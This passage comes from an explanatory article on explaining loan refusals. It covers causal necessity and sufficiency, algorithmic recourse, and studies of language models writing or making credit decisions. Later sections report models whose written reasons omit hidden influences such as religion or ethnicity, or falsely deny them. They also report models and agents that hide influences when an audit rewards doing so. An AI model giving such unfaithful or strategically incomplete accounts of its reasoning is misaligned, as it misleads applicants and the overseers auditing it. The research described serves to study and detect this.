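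*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the averaging. The quantity *v* in the Shapley formula measures sufficiency, because it is the probability of a refusal given some of Dana's entries. Averaging the increases in *v* hides which combinations of entries were enough for a refusal. The paper's algorithm instead finds the smallest sets of facts that lead to the decision with at least a chosen probability. For Dana, it would list her DTI and inquiries as one set for the lenient lender, and as two separate sets for the strict lender.

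They also measure necessity and sufficiency by degree. The sufficiency of a high DTI is P(refused | high DTI), and its necessity is P(high DTI | refused). The analyst chooses which files to calculate these probabilities from. If the files come from real applicants, the probabilities are correlations, and a high DTI scores 0.8 on both even at Lender B.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, defined causal versions. Take the people with high DTIs whom a lender refused. The causal necessity of a high DTI is the probability that the lender would have approved them with a low one. For causal sufficiency, take the people with low DTIs whom it approved, and ask how likely it is that it would have refused them with a high one. Applying both definitions to the same four groups of applicants as before, and changing only the DTI field, gives:

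| Lender | Sufficiency, observed | Necessity, observed | Sufficiency, causal | Necessity, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Strict | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.2 |

The causal scores for Lender B are zero, as they should be for an input it ignores. At the strict lender, 83% of refused applicants have a high DTI, yet lowering the DTI in the file would help only a fifth of the high-DTI applicants it refuses. It would not help Dana, because she also has many inquiries.

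Watson and colleagues accept both the observed and the causal versions because each suits different questions. That seems fair, but a letter giving the reason for a refusal needs the causal version.

### Two reasons, each enough

Lawyers and philosophers often test whether a fact caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. Changing one field in Dana's file is a test of this kind, called a "but-for" test. The strict lender would still have refused her if only her DTI or only her inquiries had been different, so the test, taken literally, implies that neither caused the refusal.

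The standard example of this pattern, called overdetermination, is a person hit by two fatal shots at once. Alice's refusal at the Old Boys' Club Bank looks similar but is a case of preemption, in which one potential cause stops another from taking effect. If someone poisons a man and a stabbing kills him before the poison works, the stabbing caused his death. But the poison would have killed him anyway, so the but-for test misses this cause too.

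Pearl and Joseph Halpern responded with a theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses Halpern's modified definition. Under this definition, a fact caused an outcome if changing the fact would have changed the outcome while certain other facts, which the analyst may choose, stayed as they were. If no single fact qualifies, a set of facts can be the cause, as long as no smaller part of the set qualifies.

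In Alice's case, we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. If she had been a man and still had never failed one, the bank would have given her the loan, so her gender caused the refusal. Changing her credit instead would not have gotten her the loan, whichever facts we held fixed.

With Dana's inquiries frozen at seven, the strict lender refuses her whatever her DTI is. Only changing both inputs reverses the decision, so the definition treats the pair as the cause and each input as part of it. A letter to her should therefore list both.

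Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a degree of responsibility for each fact, equal to 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that fact. At the lenient lender *k* is zero, so DTI and inquiries each get 1. At the strict lender *k* is one, so each gets 1/2. These scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and they differ between the two lenders, whereas the Shapley values were 0.5 at both.

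The definition can give different answers for two programs that make identical decisions. Suppose the strict lender's software checks DTI first and stops if it is too high. It never reaches Dana's inquiries, just as the bank never reached Alice's credit. If we freeze the fact that she never failed the inquiry check, her DTI is the sole cause. Software that always ran both checks would refuse the same people, so changing the inputs could not tell the two programs apart, and somebody would have to look at the code. If the software does stop early, a letter citing only DTI accurately describes what it did, but Dana will fail the inquiry check once she has fixed her DTI.

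The definition is hard to apply to a large model because the number of possible sets of variables to change and freeze grows exponentially. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), an exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact, takes a weighted average over samples of these sets. It identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables.

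The weighted average also produces degrees of causation. In one example, someone drops a match well away from a gas station. The match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a blaze. Halpern's definition counts dropping the match as a cause, just as it would if the person had been standing beside a pump. A weighted average can give dropping the match a lower score because the fire depended on such an unlikely event. However, the analyst has to choose the weights and needs a full causal model. A lender explaining its own software can meet these requirements more easily than someone explaining a fire.

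### From a field in the file to a step in Dana's life

Dana replaces several of her debts with a consolidation loan, which lowers her monthly payments from $2,250 to $1,750 and her DTI to 35%. But the company that gave her the loan checked her credit, so she now has eight recent inquiries. Lender A and the lenient lender approve her, while Lender B and the strict lender still refuse.

Suppose instead that she had started with five inquiries, one below the limit. The strict lender would have refused her only for her DTI, and could truthfully have written, "With a DTI of 35% and everything else the same, you would have got the loan." But consolidating her debts to bring her DTI down to 35% would also have raised her inquiries to six, and the lender would have refused her for that.

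The explanation was true because it held everything else the same, as Wachter and colleagues' definition requires. They left out causal models partly because accurate ones are hard to build. They also wanted people to use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their records, and for that purpose holding everything else the same is reasonable. If Dana's file still includes a car loan she has paid off, correcting the entry lowers the recorded DTI without adding the inquiry that comes with taking out a new loan.

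*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes looking for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest file that would be approved. The method needs a causal graph and an equation for each feature. In the paper's example, a person earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000, and this person's total is $200,000. In an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the person would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

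But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what the equation leaves unexplained. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance came from elsewhere.
2. Set the salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything the salary affects. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000.

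The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, where the counterfactual asked for $25,000.

A side effect can also cancel the benefit, as Dana's extra inquiry did. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also separate features that a person can act on from features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. A good recommendation for Dana would start from her possible actions. Consolidating lowers her DTI but adds an inquiry. Paying off a card from savings lowers her DTI to 40% without adding one, so with five inquiries she would satisfy the strict lender. Consolidating directly changes several inputs at once, and Karimi and colleagues left such actions for later work.

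The method was tested on German credit data, where one applicant was a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months. Under the ordinary counterfactual, he would have had to be 38 to be approved. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 refused applicants, following the counterfactuals took more effort on average than following the causal method's advice, by 39% when the model was a logistic regression and 65% when it was a decision tree.

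These figures depend on a formula that measures effort by adding up each change as a fraction of the feature's range, and applicants had no say in that formula. Karimi and colleagues prove that the causal method's advice never takes more effort than a counterfactual's when the causal model is right, so the experiment could only measure the size of the advantage in that case.

Lenders seldom know the causal model. According to *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), it has to be inferred from data and assumptions about the field, so later methods look for actions that will work with high probability. If the assumptions are wrong, that probability is wrong too. Some side effects are easy to predict without an elaborate model. For example, a lender that counts inquiries can warn Dana that applying for another loan may add one.

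### A better score or a better borrower

Karimi and colleagues' graph ends at the lender's decision, but the lender also cares whether Dana will repay. The step that gets her approved may not make her more likely to repay, in which case it is gaming, as defined earlier, rather than improvement.

Consolidating her debts may or may not make Dana more likely to repay. She pays $500 less each month, but she owes about as much as before and will probably be paying for longer. Lower payments helped the homeowners in Ganong and Noel's study but not the card borrowers in Dobbie and Song's. Dana has a mixture of debts, so her lender can't be sure which result applies.

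Gaming can also stop working. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) points out that advice which changes the prediction but not the outcome may fail once the lender refits its model. If thousands of applicants consolidate debt without becoming more likely to repay, a DTI of 35% will no longer indicate such low risk. The lender's next model will give DTI less weight, and last year's advice may no longer help an applicant who followed it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes such recommendations as moving goalposts.

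One remedy in the 2021 paper is to recommend changing only things that cause the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* requires the recommended action to improve the applicant's real chance of a good outcome. It also changes the decision system so that it predicts accurately both before and after people act. Applicants who become more likely to repay can then expect the system's predictions to reflect that. The 2026 paper also proposes designing the model and the advice together, and reports much weaker incentives to game the system and more accurate predictions.

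Making an applicant more likely to repay is a better goal than just reversing the decision, but it takes more causal knowledge. Karimi and colleagues' method requires knowing how an action changes the inputs, while methods with this goal also require knowing how it changes repayment. The evidence is mixed on whether lowering DTI improves repayment. For inquiries, there may be no action to recommend. If Lender B counts only the past year's inquiries, Dana could get its approval by not applying for credit for a year, but letting old inquiries expire wouldn't give her any more money to repay the loan.

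### What the explanation leaves out

Even with a perfect causal model, a lender would have to choose which advice to give, and Barocas and colleagues examine the assumptions behind that choice. The man in their earlier example may change jobs for a higher salary because the lender never told him that length of employment also counts. If the lender advises him to stay, he could miss out on a new job with better health insurance. In some models, more time in a job helps an applicant only up to a point and then hurts. A model might favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who takes longer than planned to follow the advice ends up worse off.

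A loan decision also includes an interest rate, and the changes that would get Dana an expensive loan may differ from those that would get her a cheap one. The lender could describe only the changes that lead to the loan more profitable for itself, and Dana would have no reason to suspect that there were others.

To give advice that suits her, the lender would have to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, since a practice meant to respect her autonomy would invade her privacy. Offering her many counterfactuals would let her choose for herself, but with enough of them anyone could reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

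The easiest change that would have reversed a refusal may not address the main reason for it. A search for easy changes will leave out race because nobody can change it, so an applicant refused because of her race might believe that the decision depended on things she could control. The principal reasons in a US notice, by contrast, are supposed to show what counted most against her, whether or not she can change it. A letter can include both the principal reasons and the easiest changes, in separate sentences.

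Wachter and colleagues suggest treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the lender has replaced its model. This would protect Dana while she spends a year paying down debt. But the lender would also have to approve people who had only gamed the old model, so lenders would probably want such promises to expire.

Günther and colleagues propose something more modest, Explanation Cards, which add to a counterfactual the conditions under which it remains valid. Their 32-year-old applicant, who planned to save for two years, was relying on two such conditions. Monotonicity here means that having more savings or income than the explanation specified can't hurt her application. Stability means that the advice still works if other features, such as her age, change somewhat while she saves. Günther and colleagues prove that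 a counterfactual with no stable region around either the applicant's file or the altered one provides no reliable information about how the model behaves.

The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, recommends opening a savings account and increasing the savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid above that amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists features that don't matter, such as housing, and changes that might alter the decision, such as a new job. The condition about the checking account is the most useful part of the card, because many people would open both accounts on the same visit to the bank.

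A lender can produce a card without a causal graph, because the conditions come from its own model. The strict lender could write to the Dana with five inquiries: "You need a DTI of 40% or less. This holds only while you have fewer than six recent inquiries." She would still have to know that consolidating her debts adds an inquiry, but the warning about inquiries would give her a reason to check.

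### A true reason followed by another refusal

Organizations increasingly use language models to explain decisions made by fixed rules. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether acting on these explanations would help. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets are over the limit. But if the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

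The study used seven sets of rules, four for controlling access to computer systems and three for determining who can get food assistance, public housing and student aid in the US. For each set, Arunkumar V drew 30 denials with a single sufficient reason and 30 with several, 420 in all. Twenty language models received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote explanations of two to four sentences. The decisions came from applying the rules, not from the models. The larger models explained only the denials with several reasons.

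Another model then listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if it passes this check. The request had to stay the same, since asking for a different kind of student aid doesn't help someone who needs a particular kind. By that standard, Karimi and colleagues' advice to borrow $800 less might not count as recourse.

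The rules alone determine when one correct reason is enough. An explanation is recourse-valid only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every set of facts that is sufficient for the denial. The lenient lender has one such set, containing Dana's DTI and her inquiries, so citing either is enough. The strict lender has two separate sets, so an explanation has to cite both inputs. Most of the real rules resemble the strict lender's. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of the denials with several reasons had no single reason that was enough. In the seventh system, the reasons shared a fact, so any one of them was enough.

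Of the 17,859 explanations of these denials that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% did not cite enough for the person to reverse the decision by changing what was cited. For Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, the figure was 79%. Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations citing enough to reverse the decision. When there were four or more independent reasons, the average fell to 84% for the commercial models and 12% for the small open models.

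Checks of correctness missed these failures. One tested whether an explanation gave a reason that had actually triggered the denial. Among the small models, when a recourse-valid explanation was compared with an invalid one, this check favored the valid one 93% of the time for denials with a single reason, but 49% of the time, no better than chance, for denials with several. An explanation that names one of three reasons passes as easily as one that names all three, so passing doesn't show whether the person still has another problem to fix.

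Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty when Arunkumar V asked them whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings out of five. When asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, the strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, ranked the valid explanation higher 97% of the time. Another judge did so only 67% of the time, so a weak judge can be unreliable even when asked the right question.

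An instruction to name every rule behind the denial increased the share of valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models that had room to improve. Asking three of the smaller models to state exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. When Arunkumar V applied the changes these models recommended, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval. Giving the same three models a computed list of all the reasons worked best, and an average of 95% of their explanations were then recourse-valid. A lender with access to its own decision rule can produce such a list.

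The cases are invented, and Arunkumar V drew them evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so the 37% does not estimate how often real applicants get bad advice. The measure is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would have changed the decision, even one that no reader would think of.

Limiting the number of reasons makes the difficulty greater. As Arunkumar V notes, a notice can follow the CFPB's guideline of no more than four reasons and still fail the applicant, because someone with five independent problems could fix all four in her letter and be refused again. No list would help applicants who were denied because of facts they could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. Such facts made between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons irreversible under the three sets of benefit rules.

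## When a language model states its own reasons

In Arunkumar V's tests, fixed rules made the decisions and language models only put them into words. Lenders can also use a language model to write letters from a conventional credit model's attributions, or to read the application, make the recommendation and explain it. Either way, Dana could get a letter citing her DTI when her DTI had nothing to do with the refusal, but the mistake arises differently in each case.

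### Letters written from another model's scores

Few applicants could interpret a SHAP value of +0.135. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested how well five language models turn such numbers into readable explanations. They trained a conventional model on each of four datasets, including one of German loan applications from the 1970s, and sampled 100 unfavorable decisions from each. For each decision, the language models received the person's details, the typical values among accepted people, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

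All five models reported at least 90% of the person's figures correctly on every dataset. They were less accurate about whether an input had counted for or against the person. On the German loans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this right 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 93%, and GPT-4o mini, a small older model, only 60.5%.

In 86% of the errors of direction, a stated reason for the refusal was actually in the person's favor. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, having no checking account and having a credit history labeled "critical" both sound bad, but they lowered the predicted risk in the German data. GPT-4o mini never described either correctly. It also tended to name the checking account as the main reason regardless of the SHAP values. That guess was wrong more often for women, so the model identified the top reason correctly for 90% of men and 65% of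 women.

A lender may count low card spending against applicants. A language model writing that lender's denial letters might well give the opposite reason, that the applicants spend too much, because it was trained on a lot of advice about credit.

Some explanations contained reasons with no basis in the data. When all three main inputs pointed toward a student passing, two of the models still generated reasons for predicting failure. Their explanations for students who had never failed a class included the claim that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The two smallest models also sometimes listed an input from outside the top three as a main reason. This could easily happen with DTI in a loan letter, because the language model is usually given the applicant's whole profile.

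The better models made few of these errors, and a lender can catch many of the rest by comparing each letter with the scores before sending it. But this check can't detect a mistake in the scores themselves. For example, conditional Shapley values attribute 30% of Lender B's refusal of Dana to DTI, and a letter that reported the scores accurately would repeat that attribution.

### A language model as loan officer

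When a language model makes the decision itself, it writes both the recommendation and the reasons as text, without producing a list of attributions to compare with its explanation. Its training data contains many statements that lenders refuse people with high DTIs, so it can write the sentence about Dana's DTI whether or not the number affected its recommendation.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) found a possible mismatch between what a model said about debt-to-income ratio (DTI) and how DTI affected its predictions. They gave three small open models the details of LendingClub loans and asked how likely each borrower was to repay. They separately asked whether DTI would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and all three models answered negatively. But SHAP values for 250 of the loans suggested that high DTIs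 raised the chance of repayment predicted by one model, Gemma-2-9B.

These SHAP values were rough estimates based on four random orders of the inputs. The question was also about DTI in general, so Gemma's answer is best read as a reasonable claim about the world. If a lender copied it into a denial letter, it would become a claim about the model, and that claim may well be false.

A more direct test is to change one fact in the application, as with Dana's file, and compare the result with what the explanation cites. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat each version or use many applications. There are four possible results:

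| | Explanation cites the fact | Explanation omits the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the decision | accurate reason | hidden influence |
| Changing it makes no difference | empty reason | accurate omission |

Suppose the model refuses Dana and cites her DTI but not her inquiries. If she is still refused when her DTI is lowered to 39%, but approved when her inquiries are lowered to two, her DTI was an empty reason and her inquiries were a hidden influence. At the strict lender, changing either problem alone wouldn't get her approved, so both would look like empty reasons. For this reason, some testers also keep one fact and remove the rest.

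### The same DTI in two decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this test to look for hidden influences on loan approval. Seven language models acted as loan officers for 2,500 invented applications, reasoning in writing before approving or rejecting each one. The researchers had another language model read 30 applications and suggest factors that might sway a biased person, so that they would not test only the biases they already suspected. A separate model then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in the suggested factor.

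An influence counted as hidden if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the explanations cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. These were the results for loans:

| Version with more approvals | Where the influence was hidden | Difference in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | five of the seven models | 1.5 to 2.8 |
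| Good English rather than poor | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal rather than casual tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Ethnic minority rather than majority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion rather than majority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, stating that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Another pair described a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model rejected the version that called him Caucasian, describing the income as suspiciously high for a janitor, and approved the version that called him African American, describing the income as strong.

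The test doesn't show that the DTI was a pretext. The model might have approved both versions if the DTI had been much lower, in which case the DTI was also a cause of the rejection. The DTI could then explain why the model rejected this applicant instead of approving him, and religion could explain why it treated the two versions differently.

A single pair is weak evidence even for that. The models gave one response to each version, with some randomness, so a few decisions would have changed if a model had been given the same application twice. The difference in approval rates across many pairs is better evidence. The rewriting may also have changed more than intended, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed influences for reasons like this. When the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants and hide it, their method detected 85% of the planted biases.

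The method also misses one kind of unfaithful explanation, because it counts a fact as cited even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement was a false denial, which is worse for the applicant than not mentioning the background at all.

### Which facts explanations name

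Hidden influences are only half of the problem, since an explanation can also cite facts that made no difference. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a score that reflects both errors. For each concept in a question, such as a person's age, they generated versions of the question with that concept changed or removed, and collected 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept *C* is

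effect(*C*) = average over changed versions of KL(answers to the changed version ‖ answers to the original)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they become more different. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

Suppose a model that decides on loans has these results for Dana:

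| Concept | Effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| DTI | 0.02 | 95% |
| Recent inquiries | 0.50 | 10% |
| Card balances | 0.05 | 40% |

The correlation is about −0.8, so a reader would do better to assume the opposite of what the explanations suggest.

Matton and colleagues found similar patterns in real models. They told GPT-4o about two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one with a low income, and asked which was incompetent. The model's explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. The model almost always declined to choose, and its explanations attributed this to the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model frequently chose the man who had asked for help, even though the question was no less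 ambiguous. They suspect that safety training makes models decline such questions when social identity comes up.

Explanations can also omit subjects that aren't delicate. On a medical exam question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. A doctor would be expected to mention vital signs, much as a loan officer would be expected to mention DTI.

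Across 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The samples were too small to rank the models, which are now several generations old.

### Picking the top three reasons

A denial notice lists only a few principal reasons, so a model has to identify the facts that mattered most. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026), by researchers at the bank BNY, tested this ability in newer models, using financial advisor recommendations rather than loan decisions. Each model read the profile of an invented client, chose one of 13 advisors, and ranked the three client features that had influenced its choice most. The test used 100 clients with 18 features each, such as age, income and financial goals.

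The paper's eight models are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, with each level counted as a separate model. Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI have all since released newer models.

To measure a feature's necessity, the researchers replaced it with a very different value and counted how often the model chose another advisor. To measure its sufficiency, they kept that feature, marked the other 17 as unknown, and counted how often the model chose the same advisor as before. They ran each test three times.

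The models' rankings agreed only weakly with the measurements. The average rank correlation was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. For necessity, the correlation ranged from 0.153 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.571 for Sonnet 5. In 57.6% of responses, a feature the model hadn't cited scored higher on necessity than the weakest of the three it had cited. For sufficiency, the figure was 58.1%. The models did this badly even though they had been instructed to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome and whether that feature alone would determine it.

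The two percentages make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are. With 15 uncited features and only three trials per test, one of the 15 will sometimes beat the weakest cited feature by luck. Having 13 advisors to choose from may matter too, because a small change in a client's profile could switch the recommendation between two similar advisors. A loan officer can only approve or refuse, which leaves fewer ways for a decision to change, so the figures can't be applied directly to lending.

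Results from a second task in the study suggest how much the setting matters. The models rated the riskiness of chatbot prompts that each contained only three or four risky elements. The correlations rose to 0.431 for necessity and 0.580 for sufficiency. An uncited element scored higher than the weakest cited one in 25.8% of responses for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency.

The models did much better at citing features that mattered in general. Across all the clients, how often they cited a feature correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity. Their explanations seem to reflect what usually affects their recommendations more accurately than what affected a particular one. A loan officer with this weakness would cite DTI in Dana's letter because DTI usually matters.

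When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, 76% of its advisor recommendations left out a feature with a higher sufficiency score than one they cited. At high reasoning effort, this fell to 40%. The order of the cited features didn't improve as consistently.

### Training models to report their influences

An automated test of explanations can also be used to train a model, by rewarding it for passing. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this way in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word, such as "secretly", or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into ordinary questions. They rewarded each model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the model's answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't.

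Before training, the correlation between whether an insertion changed a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it was close to zero. After training on hints, the correlation rose to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. Half of the test insertions had changed the answer, so if a model mentioned half of all the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean it was right about whether an insertion mattered about 83% of the time. Training on single words raised the correlations to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The gains carried over to new sets of questions, where the highest correlation was 0.691.

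Training on one kind of insertion hardly carried over to the other. The best result was Llama's 0.178 on hints after training on single words. A lender could therefore train a model to disclose the influence of hints and still get no mention of an applicant's religion.

The researchers also trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models improved at this, but their explanations still did not mention the influences they could now detect.

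The rewarded models may not have learned to describe their own decisions. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered before training began and never updated the results, although training can change a model's answers. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the answers shifting toward the old results. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its final evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If it used the original model's, a high score would show only that the trained model describes the original model's decisions well.

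How an auditor chooses which facts to check can also affect what models learn to report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that reports each fact's influence as a number between 0 and 1 (*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*). An auditor changes some of the facts a few times each to measure their influence, and the model loses points equal to the squared difference between its report and the measured influence.

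Suppose that changing Dana's inquiries reverses the decision half of the time, so their true influence is 0.5. An auditor who estimates this influence from three changes will have an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. An honest report of 0.5 therefore loses 0.083 points on average, and a report of zero loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. The model does better by reporting honestly as long as the auditor checks the inquiries whatever the report says. But an auditor with a limited budget might concentrate on the facts that the model reports as important. The inquiries would then go unchecked if the model reported their influence as zero, and the model would lose no points for the false report.

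In a simulation, an agent that maximized its score under this kind of audit reported zero influence for 36.9% of the facts and the true influence for the rest. When the choice of checks didn't depend on the report, the agent was always truthful. Spreading 10% of the checks evenly over all the facts made about 98% of its reports truthful. Giving the agent a bonus for each fact it reported led it to claim influence for facts that had none.

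Five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families also switched between hiding and reporting influences when the prompt listed the payoffs. They switched much less when they had to infer the incentive themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because training can reinforce omissions that score well even if the model never infers the incentive.

Cheah and colleagues' training avoids this problem by testing every insertion, whether or not the explanation mentions it. A regulator who tested only the reasons given in denial letters would check whether DTI mattered to Dana's refusal but not whether her religion did. A lender could then avoid scrutiny by leaving out its worst reasons.

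### Consistent behavior and actual reasoning

All of these tests compare a model's outputs with one another. Cheah and colleagues cite Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that many supposed measures of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. Pawar and colleagues say that their scores do not recover a model's internal computations, and Zhang and colleagues say that theirs depend on which changes the auditor makes.

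Despite this objection, if changing Dana's DTI in the application wouldn't change the decision, the letter fails the test and its claim about the model is false, whatever happened inside the network.

Passing is less conclusive, because the test covers only the changes somebody tried, and a model could often pass by citing whatever usually matters in cases like Dana's. A lender that wants to rely on these explanations should therefore test unusual applications, where the usual factor is present but something else decides the outcome.

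The objection has more force for the applicant whose DTI the model called insurmountable in one version of his application and acceptable in the other. The model wrote its reasoning before its decision, so the sentence about religion may have led it to write that the DTI was insurmountable, and those words may then have led it to reject him. In that case, the remark about DTI was a real step in the process, like the figure that the bank's first program forwarded to its second. But the model may already have been going to reject him, and the remark may have had no effect. Changing the application gives the same result in both cases, so a researcher would have to edit the written reasoning and see whether the decision changed, or examine the activity inside the network as the model read the application, to tell them apart.

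## Evidence from inside the network

Changing the facts in an application can't always reveal how a model got from those facts to its decision. For example, two neural networks could each read an applicant's monthly income and debt payments. The ratio network divides the payments by the income and refuses anyone above 40%. The limit network calculates 40% of the income and refuses anyone whose payments exceed that amount. The ratio network refuses Dana because her ratio is 45%, and the limit network refuses her because her payments of $2,250 exceed her limit of $2,000. Both networks make the same decision about everyone who has an income, but only the ratio network calculates a DTI.

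A letter citing Dana's DTI would be fair from either lender, since both refuse exactly the people whose ratios are above 40%. The inner workings matter more when an explanation describes steps, such as when a language model writes that it calculated the ratio and found it too high. They also help predict what happens in untested cases. An applicant with no income would make the ratio network divide by zero, while the limit network would refuse her if she had any payments.

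### Reading a ratio and using it

A network turns its inputs into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact, such as an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, from those activations. If the probe predicts well for applicants it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

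Both networks would pass this test. The limit network holds Dana's payments and her limit, so a probe that can divide will recover her DTI exactly ($2,250 / $2,000 × 40% = 45%), even though the network itself never does this division.

A probe can also succeed because of correlations between applicants' traits. Suppose Lender B switches to a network whose activations record only whether a person has many recent inquiries. A probe that predicts "high DTI" whenever the activations record many inquiries will be right for about 80% of B's applicants. It has found a correlation between the activations and DTI, just as an outside analyst could find one between B's refusals and DTI. A probe therefore provides correlational evidence about the model itself. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*,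 contrast this with replacing an activation, which they write with the same "do" notation as any other intervention.

The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) uses them to flag biased language in loan applications, such as a remark about default rates among female entrepreneurs. An active feature suggests that the text touches on gender, but it doesn't show whether gender affects a decision.

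### Giving one applicant another's ratio

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher picks a part of the network that might carry DTI, a base applicant at 55% and a source applicant at 20%, and then takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the source applicant and record the activations in that part.
2. Run it on the base applicant, overwriting the same activations with the recorded ones.
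3. Let the rest of the network finish, and see whether the decision changes.

If that part carries DTI, the network should now treat the base applicant as someone with a DTI of 20% and approve her. In the ratio network, it does. In the limit network, the only figure between the inputs and the decision is the limit, so the researcher tries swapping that. The base applicant here earns $5,000 and pays $2,750:

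| Source applicant (DTI 20%) | Prediction | Ratio network | Limit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $5,000, pays $1,000 | approves | approves | refuses |
| Earns $8,000, pays $1,600 | approves | approves | approves |

The source who earns $5,000 has the same $2,000 limit as the base applicant, so the swap changes nothing. The one who earns $8,000 has a limit of $3,200, which happens to cover the base applicant's payments. The limit network gets that case right by luck, which is why researchers try many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted:

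interchange intervention accuracy = swaps that match the prediction / all swaps

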